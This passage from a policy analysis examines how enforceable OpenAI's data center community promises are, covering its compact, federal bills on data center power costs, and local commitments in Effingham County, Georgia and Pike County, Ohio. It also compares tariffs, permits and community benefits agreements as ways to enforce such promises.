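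The two strictest bills would separate data centers from public systems. A bill from Representative Byron Donalds, a Republican, would write the pledge into law and require data centers to find their own power and water. One from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the grid and give existing ones ten years to switch.

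Separation would protect households from the cost of new lines and from higher capacity prices. But a campus off the grid would not help pay for the existing system, and a utility could not call on it to free up supply on a hot afternoon. Most such campuses would probably burn gas, at least at first, and their purchases could raise the price of gas for heating and for other power plants. OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power would make no sense under such a law, since the campus would have no grid supply to give up.

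### What the new Congress could change

Bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and decide which bills get a vote. They will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

That makes a law on data center costs more likely than a return of the tax credits. Members of both parties already sponsor such bills, and Trump has endorsed the principle in his pledge. Haq observes that Democratic and Republican candidates competed in the midterms to be seen as the strongest opponents of data centers. That opposition could also help the stricter bills, and OpenAI may have to defend grid connections against lawmakers who oppose them entirely.

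Restoring the tax credits would require Trump to undo part of his own budget law. The House could pass something like the Cheap Energy Act in 2027, but a subsidy for wind and solar is unlikely to survive a veto. Democrats also can no longer offer faster permits in exchange for the credits, because Republicans got a permitting deal in the last weeks of their majority. Before the midterms, Latitude Media's *Why fast-tracking transmission is permitting reform’s biggest hurdle* had suggested that Republicans might want such a deal while they had the most leverage.

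Some Democrats are already planning beyond this Congress. A group called Project 2029 has proposed that the next Democratic president make sweeping changes to power markets, aimed at utility monopolies (Geman, 2026, *Democrats' "Project 2029" targets utility monopolies*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, says its plan would save households about $900 each over four years through immediate relief and investment in the electricity system (Hughes, 2026, *A Plan for American Electricity Affordability*). If the wind and solar credits return only after January 2029, developers will have gone at least two and a half years without them for most new projects. Wind and solar farms that start construction then would mostly open in the 2030s, after the first phases of OpenAI's Georgia campus.

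## OpenAI's own promises and whether they can be enforced

The rules OpenAI proposes could take years to pass. Until then, people who live near its campuses have existing law and the promises the company made in the National Community Compact. The table compares those promises with the blueprint, using descriptions of both documents by EconoTimes, Deutscher and Sataua.

| Subject | What OpenAI promises in the compact | What OpenAI asks governments to require | Difference |
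|---|---|---|---|
| Power costs | To pay in full for electricity and related infrastructure | Large customers pay the additional costs they create | Close match |
| Financial assurance | To provide it before major spending begins | Similar protection from all large customers | Close match |
| Water | A plan for each site, a preference for closed-loop or low-water cooling, published use | Public reporting | Plans and cooling are promises only |
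| Noise | Independent studies before operations begin and every year afterward | Public reporting | Independent studies are a promise only |
| NDAs | None, with narrow exceptions | Similar limits for all developers | Close match |
| Jobs | Published forecasts, work with unions and training providers, yearly hiring reports | Hiring reports, training based on forecasts, early notice of purchasing plans | Early purchasing notice is a proposed rule only |
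| Community spending | Sustained investment in priorities chosen with residents | Nothing | Promise only |
| Annual reports | Yearly progress reports and a permanent local contact | Public reporting on water, energy, noise and hiring | The local contact is a promise only |
| Tax breaks | Nothing | Public terms, measurable obligations and clawbacks | Proposed rule only |

OpenAI wants every developer's tax agreements to have public terms and include clawbacks, but it does not promise either for its own. It could publish its agreements without waiting for a law.

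It is easier to see why the blueprint leaves out community spending. A state that wants money from data centers can tax them, and elected officials then decide how to spend it. A statewide rule favoring low-water cooling would also work poorly, because dry cooling uses more electricity and suits some regions better than others.

### How the promises changed after January

OpenAI made the first version of these promises in its Stargate Community plan of January 2026. It said it would pay for the power supply and grid upgrades its sites need, use less power when the grid is strained, favor low-water cooling and train local workers. It did not mention noise, NDAs or yearly reports. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) reported that many details of the plan were still unclear.

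Some of the January promises concerned money that other companies would spend. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, OpenAI's partners Oracle and Vantage Data Centers were to pay for all the new power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. In Milam County, Texas, SB Energy, a power and data center developer backed by SoftBank, planned to build most of the campus's power supply.

OpenAI's promises became more specific as it announced individual projects. In July it told residents of Effingham County, Georgia, that their electricity rates would not rise because of its campus. In August it promised Pike County, Ohio, a yearly public report. The November compact turned several such promises into general commitments and added financial assurances, noise studies and limits on NDAs.

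OpenAI's newer promises are more detailed but cover fewer places. In January, the company promised a community plan for every Stargate site, including those its partners were building. The compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. People in Port Washington can still cite the January plan unless OpenAI withdraws it, but not the compact's promises on noise, NDAs and yearly reports.

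### Campuses outside the compact

Most of the sites OpenAI has announced fall outside the compact, because another company owns or runs them.

| Site | Who builds or runs it | Does the compact cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | Probably |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, which will lease it to OpenAI | No, but OpenAI plans a separate Ohio compact |
| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI and SB Energy | Only if OpenAI ends up owning and operating it |
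| Abilene, Texas | Oracle and other partners; already running | No |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital, for Oracle and OpenAI | No |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage and Oracle | No |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | No, but Microsoft has its own commitments |

The Pike County project is the largest of these for which OpenAI has given a size. OpenAI has agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there, compared with 3.2 gigawatts of total power in Effingham County. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years.

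OpenAI has a practical reason for the limit, since it cannot order a noise study on Oracle's land or decide how Related Digital deals with local officials. But a tenant that leases a whole campus for 20 years can ask for lease terms that cover both. OpenAI's promise of yearly reports on the Pike County site shows that it can make commitments about a campus it does not own.

In January, OpenAI cited a statement by Abilene's mayor that the campus there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. For its own future campuses, OpenAI has promised to publish the figures residents would need to check such a claim, but the promise doesn't cover Abilene because that campus is outside the compact.

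The public rules in the blueprint could apply to partner-built sites, but they would have less effect on existing agreements. A legislature could require every operating data center to report its water use, including the one in Abilene. It would have more trouble rewriting power contracts that a commission has already approved, such as the 19-year contracts for Saline Township. New rules on NDAs and tax breaks would normally apply only to later agreements.

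Ohio still has time to set terms for most of the Pike County project. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to come online in 2028, largely using existing transmission lines, but the later phases need new transmission lines and power plants, some of them gas-fired.

### Effingham County, Georgia

OpenAI announced its Effingham County campus, called Project Camellia, on July 22, 2026. The campus would cover 1,400 acres and could create up to 1,000 permanent jobs. County leaders said the project could let them eliminate the county's property tax on homeowners' main residences, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* (2026).

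The company has also pledged $80 million in community benefits beyond its taxes. Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI* reports that it will spend the money over the project's lifetime on priorities such as schools, health care and housing. If that lifetime is 25 years, the length of the electricity contract with Georgia Power, the pledge averages $3.2 million a year. The total is 0.4 percent of the campus's $20 billion cost.

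The best-known part of the pledge is a $4.8 million grant for free school breakfasts and lunches. It covers only the 2026-27 school year, according to WSB-TV's *OpenAI $4.8M grant provides student meals for Effingham County families* (2026). Effingham County has 14,000 students, so the grant comes to about $343 per student. Repeating it every year for 25 years would cost $120 million, more than the whole pledge. OpenAI also gave $2 million for trails in a county park (the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Gives $2 Million for Effingham County's Atlas Park*, 2026).

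These promises differ in who could enforce them. OpenAI has a signed contract with Georgia Power, and either company could sue the other for breaking it. Residents are not parties to that contract, but they can complain to the Georgia Public Service Commission.

OpenAI's promise that residents' rates will not rise depends partly on the same commission. The company says the commission's rules prohibit passing the campus's costs on to existing customers. Georgia's legislature considered a bill this year to write such a ban into law but did not pass it (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026, *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*). Future commissioners could therefore weaken the protection without a vote of the legislature.

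The $80 million has less legal support. OpenAI describes it as a pledge, and Data Centre Magazine names no county body that has signed a contract for it. The school district could probably sue for the meals money if it has a grant agreement. It is hard to see who would have a legal claim to the part that OpenAI has not yet assigned to anyone.

OpenAI plans to develop a Georgia Community Compact with residents and local organizations. It has promised yearly audits, which could show that it had fallen behind on its commitments, but the auditor could not penalize it.

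OpenAI held an open house the day after the project was announced. People there said they felt blindsided and asked why there had been no public meetings or votes beforehand, according to the Coastal Courier's *Open AI comes to Effingham* (2026). Local officials had known about the project before residents did. The head of the county's industrial development authority told Data Centre Magazine that the authority had worked closely with the school district and the county commissioners during "initial feasibility discussions".

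The project also has local supporters. Susan Kraut, president of the county's chamber of commerce, expects it to bring work to local contractors and ease the tax burden on homeowners. But the Effingham Herald's *Georgia Data Center Regulations Sought as OpenAI Project Advances* (2026) reported that in September, state regulators joined environmental advocates in calling for stronger rules on data centers.

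In early November, around the time OpenAI released the compact, the county commissioners postponed a vote on the campus's site plan until November 17. Commissioner Roger Burdette wanted clearer assurances about noise and safety before supporting the plan, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). OpenAI has promised independent noise studies, but these would not limit the noise. The delay gave the commissioners a chance to get an enforceable limit.

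Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in October that "trust is earned over long periods of time" and would depend on whether the company kept its commitments (the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI CFO*, 2026).

### Pike County, Ohio

SB Energy and OpenAI have each committed $40 million to the community in Pike County. OpenAI says families there named childcare as a priority, and the two companies have together pledged $6 million for it. OpenAI forecasts that the project will create 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 and 2,500 long-term jobs.

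OpenAI puts the benefits for Pike County and Ohio at more than $160 million. Slightly over half of that is $84 million in credits for Codex, its own coding tool. About 844,000 students across Ohio can each claim $100, so the total reaches $84 million only if all of them do. The credits probably also cost OpenAI less than their face value. The remaining $80 million is a better guide to what the campus will bring to Pike County.

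SB Energy, not OpenAI, will pay for the grid upgrades and transmission lines. OpenAI starts paying rent only as SB Energy completes each part of the data center. If demand for AI falls before then, the utility's other customers depend on SB Energy's ability to pay. Nvidia, whose chips the campus will use, has agreed to provide credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 gigawatts, roughly half the project. Such support normally protects lenders. The utility would need its own guarantee to protect households, and the blueprint asks commissions to require one.

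The companies have agreements with each other. The project's memorandum of understanding with the building trades unions may state the parties' intentions without binding them. OpenAI is still working on an Ohio Community Compact with residents, officials, schools and unions, and says the compact will turn the company's principles into "specific, public measures".

Specific measures would help residents see whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Residents could sue over a broken promise only if the compact were also a contract, signed by someone with the right to enforce it.

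### Why a published promise is hard to enforce

In American law, a promise usually becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return. OpenAI published the compact without asking residents for anything, so a court would probably not treat it as a contract. Courts make an exception for people who reasonably relied on a promise and lost money as a result. A town that built a water main because OpenAI had promised to pay for it might win such a case, but a resident disappointed by a late noise report would not, because the resident lost no money.

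A state attorney general could try to sue under consumer protection law if OpenAI made a promise it never meant to keep. That intent would be difficult to prove, especially for a promise that runs for decades.

Vague wording makes a promise hard to enforce even in a contract. The economist Severin Borenstein argues in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that "pay your own way" is not a simple solution. If OpenAI and a county disagreed about the full cost of serving a campus, a judge would first have to decide how to divide the cost of a power plant that also serves other customers. Courts rarely make such decisions, which are routine for utility commissions.

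Klaus and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, make a similar argument about the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They think the pledge addresses the two main risks to households, which are shared costs and equipment built for demand that never arrives. As evidence of the second risk, they cite an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that as much as half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 might not materialize.

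But the pledge is general, and the federal government does not set retail electricity prices. Klaus and MacCarthy conclude that states have to turn the pledge into tariffs and rules for dividing costs. They want legislatures to set the policy and direct utility commissions to carry it out, possibly with a model tariff from the national association of commissioners.

By their account, states had enacted only parts of the pledge by July 2026. California told its commission to study whether data centers shift costs to other customers but did not forbid them from doing so. Texas made large customers pay upfront to connect but rejected separate tariffs for them. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro wants to give the state's tax exemption for data centers only to projects that meet his standards, including paying for the new power plants they need. The state expects the exemption to cost more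 than $517 million a year by 2030-31, so losing it would be a serious penalty.

Klaus and MacCarthy are right that only states can make most of these promises binding. They are less convincing in claiming wide agreement that other customers' rates will rise without new rules, since studies of past bills disagree even about whether data centers raised or lowered them. They disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings.

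Their evidence suggests that enforcing the pledge would leave many residents unsatisfied. In a Gallup poll they cite, only 15 percent of people who opposed data centers mentioned energy costs, while half mentioned the effect on resources. In the poll Gioino cites, power prices were the top reason, so the results may depend on how pollsters ask the question. Either way, an electricity tariff can't enforce OpenAI's promises about water, noise or community spending.

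### Tariffs, permits and community benefits agreements

A tariff is the strongest tool for enforcing promises about electricity costs. Once a commission approves one, the utility must charge the rates it sets, and a private deal for a lower price is generally invalid unless the commission also approves it. Customers who think the utility is breaking the rules can complain to the commission, which is much cheaper than going to court. But a tariff offers no protection against customers below its threshold, and Martucci reports that the average threshold for large-load tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025.

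Commitments on noise and water fit better in permits. Under a conditional use permit, a city or county allows a data center only if it meets listed conditions, such as a maximum noise level at the nearest house. If the operator breaks a condition, the local government can fine it or, in serious cases, revoke the permit. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), which aims to stop what it calls rampant data center expansion, recommends these permits to local governments.

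A permit is less useful where the land already has the right zoning, as in Effingham County. The commissioners there can still review the site plan, but officials usually have less freedom to reject a site plan than a rezoning. The US Supreme Court also requires any land or money a government demands for a permit to be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A county could make a developer pay for a road its trucks will damage, but probably not for free school meals.

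Residents can seek benefits like these through a community benefits agreement, a contract between a developer and local groups or a local government. The groups usually offer to support the project, or at least not to oppose it, and in return the developer agrees to particular payments, hiring targets or limits. If the developer breaks the agreement, the groups that signed it can sue.

A developer may pay a lot to avoid organized opposition before the main local vote, but residents have little left to offer afterward. The agreement has to bind any later owner of the campus. It should also state in advance what the company owes for each failure, because a small neighborhood group can't afford years of litigation over damages.

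OpenAI could make its local compacts enforceable by signing them as community benefits agreements. For the $80 million promised in Effingham County, the agreement could require $3.2 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and give the county the right to sue if a payment is late. Without a payment schedule, OpenAI could leave most of the spending to the last years of the project and still keep its promise.

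### Microsoft, Anthropic and Google

Microsoft pledged in its five-part plan of January 2026 to pay utility rates high enough to cover its power costs and to invest in replenishing water (Ramesh, 2026). It also said it would not ask local governments to lower its property taxes. OpenAI makes no promise about property taxes in the compact, although a town could check such a promise more easily than most of the ones OpenAI does make, because tax agreements generally need a public vote.

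Anthropic's pledge is broader than OpenAI's because it also covers price increases that its data centers cause for other customers. The promise to cover those increases is the hardest of these promises to verify.

Google's Wyoming pledge applies to a single $17 billion data center, according to Deutscher. It covers much less than a national promise, but regulators can compare it with a specific utility contract.

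Of these four companies, only Anthropic was not an original signer of the White House pledge. All four can change their voluntary policies, and households would have little recourse unless a tariff or contract already includes the same terms.

### Why a company would ask for rules on itself

A binding rule could help OpenAI in two ways. It could reassure residents, who have reason to doubt a promise that the company can drop when money is short. It would also make rivals pay for the grid upgrades they need. Without such a rule, a developer that had promised to pay for $200 million of upgrades at a site would start with a $200 million disadvantage against a rival for the same site that could get the utility to spread the cost among all its customers.

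This explanation fits the request for financial assurance, which would cost OpenAI money at every campus it builds and has little appeal as publicity.

A more skeptical explanation is that OpenAI wants moderate rules to avoid strict ones. Many states are already adopting the rules it asks for, so it gives up little by supporting them. When the House passed a bill in September 2026 to stop data center costs from shifting to other customers, the consultancy ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The blueprint omits the measures that would restrict OpenAI most, such as size limits, smaller tax breaks or a requirement to add as much power as it uses.

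OpenAI has also opposed rules that resembled its own earlier proposals. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of advanced AI models, included risk-management measures similar to those OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for in testimony to Congress. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* reports that the company opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. This shows that a general call for rules is weak evidence of support for a specific one. But a company can support a principle and still object to a particular bill, and one case about AI models does not show how OpenAI will act on electricity.

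Both explanations are probably partly true. The skeptical one better explains what OpenAI left out, while the desire to bind rivals better explains why it included financial assurance. Legislators do not need to decide between them, because a law would bind OpenAI whatever its reasons for requesting it. They can learn more by asking the company to support a bill with specific percentages, contract lengths and penalties. Georgia would be a good place to ask, since its legislature has already rejected one such bill and OpenAI plans to build a 3.2-gigawatt campus there.
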